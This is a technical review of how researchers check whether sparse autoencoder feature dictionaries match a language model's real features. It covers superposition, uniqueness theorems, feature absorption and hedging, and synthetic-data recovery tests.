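# Validating sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries beyond sparsity and reconstruction error

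## What a feature dictionary is and what it would mean for it to be right

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the larger network represents, such as text in Arabic or a mention of tennis. After 2023, SAEs became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how neural networks compute their outputs.

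An SAE is trained to reproduce the network's activity accurately while using few dictionary entries at a time. Many different dictionaries can do both about equally well, so good scores don't establish whether the entries match anything in the network. Most work on validating SAEs is therefore a search for other evidence. "Match" can mean several things, and the evidence needed depends on which meaning is intended.

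### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists, and the last layer converts them into a prediction of the next token. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a set of fixed proportions among the d numbers.

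Some activations are the outputs of neurons, the hidden units in the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's list of numbers separately. Researchers tried for years, with poor results, to understand networks one neuron at a time, since neurons are ready-made units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to unrelated kinds of input like this is called polysemantic.

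The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

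Representing more features than there are dimensions works only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose five features have directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only feature 1, reduced to 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive.

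The superposition hypothesis is that large networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so any two features would interfere only slightly. Each neuron would then take part in many features, and studying neurons one at a time would not isolate individual features.

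A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, because firing on unrelated inputs can lower the network's loss. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the network gets that case right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7.

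Work published in 2026 disputed this whole diagnosis. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than at what activates them, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the token "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password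 cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Not everyone agrees. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements of 23 open models, in which larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. If the neuron camp is right, SAEs are less necessary than they seemed, but validation is still needed, because a list of neurons is also a dictionary and someone has to show that its entries are the right ones.

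### How a sparse autoencoder works

Call one activation vector x. The encoder computes a number for each latent, a latent being one learned unit of the SAE:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. W, b, D and c are all learned, by minimising

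L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The sum, called an L1 penalty, penalizes feature activity, and λ sets its weight. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of SAE quality, describes this as the standard design and adds that the decoder directions keep a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

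Later variants mostly change how the SAE decides which latents may fire:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original design, as above.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK makes the same cut across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays silent.
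- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, so that the earliest latents have to give a passable reconstruction without the later ones.

Researchers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average squared distance of x from its mean, so at 0.8 the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation. Researchers often add a behavioural measure, loss recovered. They run the language model with x̂ in place of x and compare its loss with that of the intact model and that of a model with the layer's output set to zero. Loss recovered is the share of the gap between those last two that the reconstruction closes.

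None of these numbers is enough to show that a dictionary is right. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still give no insight into the model. It could do this by using a separate latent for every input.

### Five things "right" can mean

One can divide a computer program by page, by line or by function. Each division covers the whole text, but only the division into functions follows how the program works, so a reader can study one function alone, change it and predict what will happen. People who train SAEs want to divide a network into its own parts in the same way. Saying that an SAE has done this involves at least five separate claims.

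- Coherence: each latent responds to one describable thing.
- Use: the network's later computation depends on what the latent captures.
- Atomicity: the latent is neither a merger of several features nor a fragment of one.
- Reproducibility: another training run would find it too.
- Completeness: the dictionary leaves out nothing important.

A dictionary can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them, so it could learn a latent for a coherent pattern in the text that the rest of the network ignores. A bias in the training method could also make every run merge the same features into one latent, so a reproducible latent could still be wrong.

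*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the standard illustration of failed atomicity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use a single "blue square" latent. Both reconstruct the input. The larger SAE has the lower L0 and each of its latents is easy to describe, but they do not show that the network handles colour and shape separately.

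Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a different list of requirements: non-redundancy, completeness, monosemanticity (that is, coherence), no dead units and few active units per input. The list omits reproducibility, and they grant that meeting all five requirements would not be enough for causal use. Coherence is a property of single latents, so judging a whole dictionary by it requires deciding how much each latent counts. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Zhang and Wang found that the dominant latents are systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. They point out that a plain average over thousands of latents hides this difference, a problem that applies to almost any score in this field.

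### The Arabic-script feature

The first detailed attempt to check individual latents on several of these counts dates from 2023, and it set the pattern for much that followed. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They then examined a handful of latents closely, among them one labelled A/1/3450 that seemed to respond to Arabic script. (They call the latent itself a feature.)

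The researchers first tested specificity, or whether the text is Arabic when the latent fires. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training text overall. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share ranged from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The case for coherence is therefore very good for strong activations and rather poor for weak ones. They argue that weak activations matter less because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation.

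Sensitivity is the converse, whether the latent fires when the text is Arabic. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score. Some of the misses were systematic. The latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic latent did. When the tokeniser split a character in two, A/1/3450 fired on the last piece and yet another latent fired on the first. The dictionary had divided Arabic script among several latents. The network may divide it the same way, or a dictionary of another size might have divided it differently. The correlation cannot distinguish these possibilities, so whether the latent is atomic remains an open question.

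The evidence that the model uses the latent was causal. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the model was given the numbers from 1 to 10 to continue, with the latent held at its highest observed value, it generated text that matched the Arabic interpretation. This evidence carries more weight than the specificity figures because SAE training doesn't use effects on the model's output, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that those effects will match the interpretation.

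They also checked that the SAE had not simply reproduced an existing neuron. They searched each neuron's 20 strongest examples and found only one Arabic example in total. The neuron whose activity tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This check shows that the SAE found something a survey of neurons using 2023 methods would have missed, but it does not directly support any of the five claims.

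The last comparison used a second model, identical except for its random seed, with its own separately trained dictionary. The closest latent in that dictionary also responded to Arabic script, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Their effects on the output had a much lower correlation of 0.23, which the researchers attributed to noise among tokens largely unrelated to either latent. The match is impressive because both the network and the SAE had changed, but a failure to match would not have shown which change was responsible.

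A test on one latent cannot show that a dictionary is complete. The dictionary as a whole recovered 79% of the loss, and a larger one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The researchers also say they cherry-picked cases, including A/1/3450, that a computer could easily recognise. Arabic is easy to recognise because it has its own blocks of Unicode characters. Most latents can't be checked so easily, and the typical latent had a looser match in the second model, with a median correlation of 0.72.

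### A true list or a useful description

Researchers disagree about what a dictionary could be, and this disagreement underlies the individual checks. On one view, the network has a definite list of features, and an SAE either finds them or fails to. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features, but they conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would return and smaller SAEs summarise.

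Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have since turned the conjecture into a theory. They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and is allowed very few words, might invent "sidewalktree". But describing a tree standing alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so a speaker trying to be economical would return to "tree" and "sidewalk". Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for activations. If every activation is exactly a sparse sum of elementary features, and those features occur in rich enough combinations, then no other comparably economical dictionary can describe the activations exactly. They acknowledge that this does not prove such features exist, and remark that so strong a conclusion might count as evidence against the premise.

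Leask and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they argue that SAEs do not find such a set. In their experiments, a latent for Einstein breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. On this view, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, much as a road map and a geological map of the same county do.

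Each view may be right about some features. In GPT-2, an older language model, activations for the names of the weekdays form a circle. A dictionary can divide this circle into seven pieces or three, and the circle itself gives no reason to prefer either division. Bricken and colleagues also noted that if features form continuous families, there may be no correct number of them.

The choice of view changes what counts as a failure. If there is a true list of features, a latent that disappears when someone retrains the SAE is an error in one of the two runs. A "blue square" latent is also an error if the network represents colour and shape separately. If dictionaries are descriptions, two runs may differ and both be useful, and the right level of detail depends on what the dictionary is used for. Even then, latents must be coherent and used by the network, because a description that nobody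 can state doesn't help a reader, and one that the network's later computation does not use describes the training text rather than the network.

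## When sparsity and reconstruction determine the dictionary, and when they do not

An SAE may fail to find a network's features even if the network has a definite list of them. Success depends on whether a single dictionary does best on both reconstruction and sparsity, and whether that dictionary is the right one. Mathematicians studied this problem, called dictionary learning, long before SAEs existed, and have clear answers for idealised data, but language-model activations depart from the ideal in several known ways. For example, when a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one, the dictionary with the lowest loss can be wrong even though it reconstructs everything perfectly.

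### When a sparse code is unique

In the easier version of the problem, the dictionary is known and we only need to find the code, which is the list of latent activations for one input. A code is K-sparse if at most K of them are non-zero. Suppose the model's activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: "blue" along the horizontal axis, "square" along the vertical axis, and "blue square" halfway between them. The point (2, 1) equals 2 × blue + 1 × square, but it also equals 1 × blue + √2 × blue square. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly and use two latents, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction error or the number of active latents.

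The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that cancel out under some choice of non-zero weights. Here it is 3, because blue + square − 1.41 × blue square = 0 and no two of the directions are parallel. If the spark is greater than 2K, every K-sparse code is unique, because subtracting two different K-sparse codes for the same point would leave at most 2K directions that cancel out. In the example, codes with one active latent are unique (3 is more than 2), but codes with two are not (3 is less than 4). The same is true of any dictionary that contains two features and their exact combination, however many dimensions it has.

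Computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so it is impractical for a large dictionary. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, is easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. If a weighted sum of s directions is zero, the other s − 1 directions must offset the one with the largest weight, and each can offset at most a fraction μ of it. So s is at least 1 + 1/μ, and K-sparse codes are guaranteed to be unique if μ is below 1/(2K − 1). In the example μ is 0.71, which is low enough for K = 1, but the guarantee for K = 2 requires μ below 0.33.

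This test is very strict. An SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations would need a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. But the coherence of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can't be lower than about 0.033, a limit known as the Welch bound, so no SAE of that shape can pass. The codes of such an SAE may still be unique, but this test can't show that they are.

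The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires the dictionary D to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If this holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2K active latents, then no two K-sparse codes produce the same reconstruction. Large sets of random directions usually have this property. Checking it for a particular dictionary means checking every combination of latents, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 from 4,096.

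### Where trained SAEs fall short

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, list three obstacles to applying this theory to real SAEs. One is the computation needed to check restricted isometry. Another is that most SAE designs don't allow negative activations, so trained dictionaries often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, which have a coherence close to 1. The classical results allow negative weights, so it's unclear how far they apply to these dictionaries.

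The remaining obstacle is the encoder. The theory is about the best sparse code for an input, but an SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, which may not find it. Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built from 4,096 known directions, using SAEs that allow negative activations. Dictionaries from different training runs matched well, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 49%. When a standard sparse-coding solver chose the latents from those same dictionaries, the overlap was 91%, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder.

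One result that seems to settle the matter in favour of SAEs assumes zero reconstruction error, which SAEs on language models don't get near. According to Wang and colleagues, Song and others showed in 2025 that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark above 2k. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained left a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1.

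They therefore prove a weaker theorem, which needs restricted isometry only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. If two SAEs meet this condition, have low error and use their latents in varied enough combinations, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same. The differences shrink to zero as the error does. The theorem is about agreement between the two SAEs, not directly about the network. They also prove that sharing a dictionary doesn't guarantee the same codes. For some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs, much as the point (2, 1) has two codes.

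### The atomic-feature theorems

The theory that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026 starts from a postulate about the network. There are M directions, the columns of a matrix A, and every activation vector f(x) is exactly a non-negative combination of at most K of them:

f(x) = A z(x)

The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K active features. Any 2K of them are then linearly independent (the spark of A is greater than 2K), so the activation vector determines the feature values z(x).

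The uniqueness theorem also assumes K-richness. For every set of K features, the inputs that activate only those features must vary enough in their activation strengths that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For K = 2, this means that the two strengths occur in infinitely many proportions. The condition applies to possible inputs, not only to a training set, but it is still demanding, because every combination of K features, however odd, must occur in some input. It also excludes strict hierarchies, in which "labrador" is never active without "dog", because it requires inputs that activate "labrador" and K − 1 other features but not "dog".

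Under these assumptions, any other exact dictionary that also meets the isometry condition needs at least K active features per input. If it has fewer than M directions, some inputs need at least 2K. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary in a different order. For example, with a million features and K = 50, a dictionary with one fewer direction would need at least 100 active features on some input.

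The colour-and-shape example does not satisfy richness, so it is not a counterexample. Nine combined latents can describe each object with one active latent instead of two only because blue and square always appear in the same proportion. If their strengths varied independently, as richness requires, one fixed "blue square" direction could not reproduce every mixture.

The proof works the same way. Any K true features span a K-dimensional space, and the data fill it. A rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of latents, so the span of one of those sets must contain the whole space. Two such spaces that share exactly one feature intersect in a line, which is that feature's direction. The version for smaller dictionaries needs a longer counting argument.

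These results assume that atomic features exist, so they can't show that they do. Similarly, a proof that an equation has at most one whole-number solution doesn't show that it has any. Training an SAE doesn't provide the evidence either, because training returns a dictionary whatever data it is given. The theorem also only compares exact dictionaries, and trained dictionaries are not exact.

The recovery principle is the part of the theory meant for imperfect dictionaries. It concerns a dictionary of size m, smaller than M, whose error on some training distribution is within a constant factor of the best possible. It assumes that every input has exactly K active features, that the dictionary may use K latents, that feature strengths vary smoothly, and that whenever one feature is active, any other has some minimum chance of being inactive. Let T(m) be the summed frequency of all features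 beyond the m most common. Then the dictionary recovers, to any chosen accuracy, every feature whose frequency is at least C × T(m), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M.

Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more of the common features, starting with the most common, but the guarantee covers only a small share of the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², the guarantee for a dictionary of size m covers on the order of √m features, or about 100 for a dictionary of 10,000, up to a constant factor. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share. They have also tested the principle on real embedding models by comparing dictionaries of different sizes and from different data.

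### Absorption

Hierarchies are common in language, and the loss function fails most clearly on them. Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of tokens and a child feature on 4%, always together with the parent. Their directions are orthogonal, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. A rival dictionary keeps the parent direction but replaces the child direction with the sum of the two, scaled to length 1.

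| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (6% of tokens) | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (4% of tokens) | both latents at 1 | merged latent at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean L0 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mean L1 cost | 0.14 | 0.117 |

The merged dictionary is sparser by either measure and reconstructs no worse, so better training would make an SAE more likely to learn it. Its parent latent never fires when the parent feature is absent, but it fails to fire on 40% of the tokens where the feature is present. This failure is called absorption, because the child's latent has taken over the parent's direction on tokens where both features are present.

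*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and proved a general version, in which the child's latent can take over any fraction of the parent's direction. The L1 penalty falls steadily as that fraction rises. In a toy model with four orthogonal features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but learned the merged solution when one feature could occur only with another.

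This effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths. When the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent fired only weakly alongside the child, at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on tokens with both features.

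### First letters in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a token's first letter as the general feature, because they could determine it for every token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete a new one. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the activations. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model, and found that none of the SAEs did as well as the probes.

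Latent 6510, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3, appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it doesn't fire on the token "short", even though the model can spell the token and a probe for words that start with S classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fires there instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

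Ablation confirmed that the model was using the probe's direction in latent 1085. Removing this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, ablating what was left had no significant effect. Looking only at examples where latent 6510 fires would not have revealed that it fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

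They turned this into a metric in four steps.

1. Find the latents that track a letter, allowing for splitting. Another latent counts if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

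The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. Allowing for splitting matters because splitting can be harmless. For example, one SAE has separate latents for capital L and lowercase l that together cover the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The metric probably undercounts, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token. They chose the metric's thresholds by inspecting cases by hand. Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, in which "short" always starts with S, so these rates may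 not carry over to looser relations between topics.

### Hedging, and features that always occur together

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but narrower ones have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together because doing so reduces reconstruction error.

For example, suppose there is room for only one latent, with no bias term, to represent the parent and child from the table. If it points exactly along the parent direction, it misses the child completely on 4% of tokens, for a mean squared error of 0.04. The best single direction is the parent plus half the child, which corresponds to neither feature but halves the error to 0.02. The latent fires on the same 10% of tokens either way, so L0 doesn't change.

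In the researchers' toy models, hedging occurred even without a hierarchy. If two features were positively correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty could prevent it. If they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature regardless of the penalty. Giving the SAE a latent for each of these correlated features prevented hedging, but a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

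One experiment measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, they should give up part of their directions to the new ones. The hedging score was how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new latents' directions, minus their shift along random directions. It was high for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents and fell with size, but was still above zero at 65,536. The random baseline is rather lenient, because the new latents follow the data and random directions don't, so the score may count some ordinary drift as hedging. A single example from an SAE with 8,192 latents is more convincing. The one latent added to it came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute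 that links a page to its stylesheet.

Changing the width therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs, whose earliest latents have to work as a small dictionary, show less absorption but more hedging. Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much the small dictionaries count in the loss so that the two errors partly cancel. This improved several benchmark scores in Gemma-2-2B, but they don't expect it to remove both errors.

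The extreme case is two features that always occur together. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, the data contain only their sum, and one latent for the sum reconstructs it perfectly at half the L0. More data of this kind can't determine how to divide the sum into two parts. Letting the ratio vary helps little, because any two directions in the same plane that are far enough apart to enclose the data will reconstruct it with two active latents, and the true pair is only one such choice. This is why Peng et al. and Nelson et al. both assume that no two features always co-occur. Later layers of the network may well use the two features differently, but finding that out requires an intervention, or data in which one feature occurs without the other.

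### What holds for any optimal dictionary

All of these examples begin with known features. Without that assumption, Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that a dictionary must satisfy to minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty on any dataset. Dorrell assumes the codes are optimal, so the analysis doesn't account for the limits of real encoders.

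The main condition relates the angle θ between two latents' decoder directions to the latents' activations. If z₂ is latent 2's activation, with mean μ₂ and minimum m₂ over all inputs, then −cos θ must lie within the range of (z₂ − μ₂)/(μ₂ − m₂) on the inputs where latent 1 is off. Independent, rarely active latents satisfy this easily, because each one varies widely while the other is off.

A parent feature and its child fail the condition unless their directions are identical. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, so the only value in the example above is (0 − 0.04)/0.04 = −1, and the condition then requires cos θ = 1. A parent-child pair with different directions is therefore unstable. Splitting and absorption both remove the instability by replacing the pair with latents that never fire together. Hedging follows from a related condition on the features the dictionary leaves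 out. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

Dorrell also explains the pairs of opposite latents. If the data vary along a single line and fewer than half of the points are at the minimum value, the best dictionary uses two latents pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair may therefore represent one quantity that the SAE has split between two latents.

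With unlimited latents, the optimum gives each distinct direction in the data its own latent, so making a dictionary wider need not reveal the true features. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that input would reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty, because when two vectors point in different directions, the length of their sum is less than the sum of their lengths.

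Dorrell checked the main condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE ran on other layers, on French or German text, or on code. Passing this check is evidence that training went well on that data, but not that the latents match the network, because a dictionary with absorption passes while the true parent and child features fail.

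Peng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about hierarchies, namely that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire with the parent and with each child. The two theories are compatible because their assumptions differ. Dorrell's loss penalizes all activation, while Peng and colleagues allow K active latents, with no benefit from using fewer. They also let the child be stronger than the parent, which would make the parent latent's activation negative in a merged dictionary, where it equals the parent's strength minus the child's.

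Peng and colleagues argue that parent latents disappear only at intermediate dictionary sizes or when the SAE can use too few latents at once. With one latent available for pet, dog and cat, an SAE learns a blend that fires for all pets. With two, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, with no general pet latent. With three, it can learn a separate latent for each. TopK SAEs are closer to this setting than L1 SAEs, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too. Peng and colleagues can reply that k was too small.

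## Tests on data and models whose true features are known

The uniqueness theorems apply to dictionaries with little or no error, but trained SAEs are not that accurate. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether ordinary training finds the right features. In the simplest kind, researchers choose a set of directions to serve as the true features, add a few of them together to produce each artificial activation, and train an SAE on the activations alone. They then count how many of the chosen directions have a close match among the decoder directions.

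### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, typically close to 1. In one setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 300,000. Both settings had an average of 20 active features per input. The researchers gave every SAE the correct size, 3,200 latents, and the correct target L0 of 20. They scored each feature by its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction.

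In the constant-frequency setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. That threshold isn't strict, since a latent halfway between two features whose similarity to each other is 0.3 would exceed it for both.

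The three designs failed even though the problem has a unique answer. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark of the true dictionary is 101, well over twice the number of active features.

But that answer is hard to find. Suppose all strengths are 1 and an encoder measures how far each activation extends along each feature's direction. The measurement for an active feature is about 1, but interference from the other active features has a standard deviation of about 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 inactive features would therefore also have measurements above 1.

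TopK was subject to the same interference. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because its hard limit on the number of active latents for every input allows fewer alternative solutions. This can't fully explain the result, because the number of active features varies from input to input, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to this variation.

In the variable-frequency setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

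### Why frequent features come first

The loss function is part of the reason. Ignoring a feature of strength 1 that is active on a fraction p of inputs adds about p to the mean squared error. Missing one feature at the top of the frequency range therefore adds as much error as missing 20,000 at the bottom. In this setting, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK's result is much better when features are weighted by how often they occur, but the weighted result is of little use to someone looking for a rare feature.

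SAEs also learn rare features more slowly, as Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. For a feature that occurs on its own with frequency p, the average gradient on its decoder direction is proportional to p times the remaining error. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the error shrinks as e^(−ηpt) over training time t, so a feature a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn. Adam, which many standard SAEs use, reduces this gap by rescaling the gradients. In a simplified analysis with power-law frequencies, the slowest direction still takes at least ten times as long when the frequencies differ by a factor of a hundred.

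Vafaii and colleagues built an alternative, BeFOND, whose learning rule compensates for frequency. It has no encoder and computes each code over several rounds. Once one latent accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents get less credit for that part. In a test on synthetic data, with 16,384 features and as many latents, BeFOND beat the standard SAEs at both recovering directions and detecting the rarest quarter of the features. So at least some of the features that ordinary SAEs miss can be learned from the same data.

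### Setting L0 wrongly

Korznikov and colleagues set their SAEs' L0 to the true value, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of setting it wrong. They began with five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When they made the correlation negative, the four latents gained a negative component of it instead.

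This resembles hedging, but the dictionary has too few active latents on each input rather than too few latents overall. In both cases, blending correlated features reduces the reconstruction error.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correct latents. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on that plot the wrong dictionary would look better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 late in training kept many incorrect latents,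 whereas one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features.

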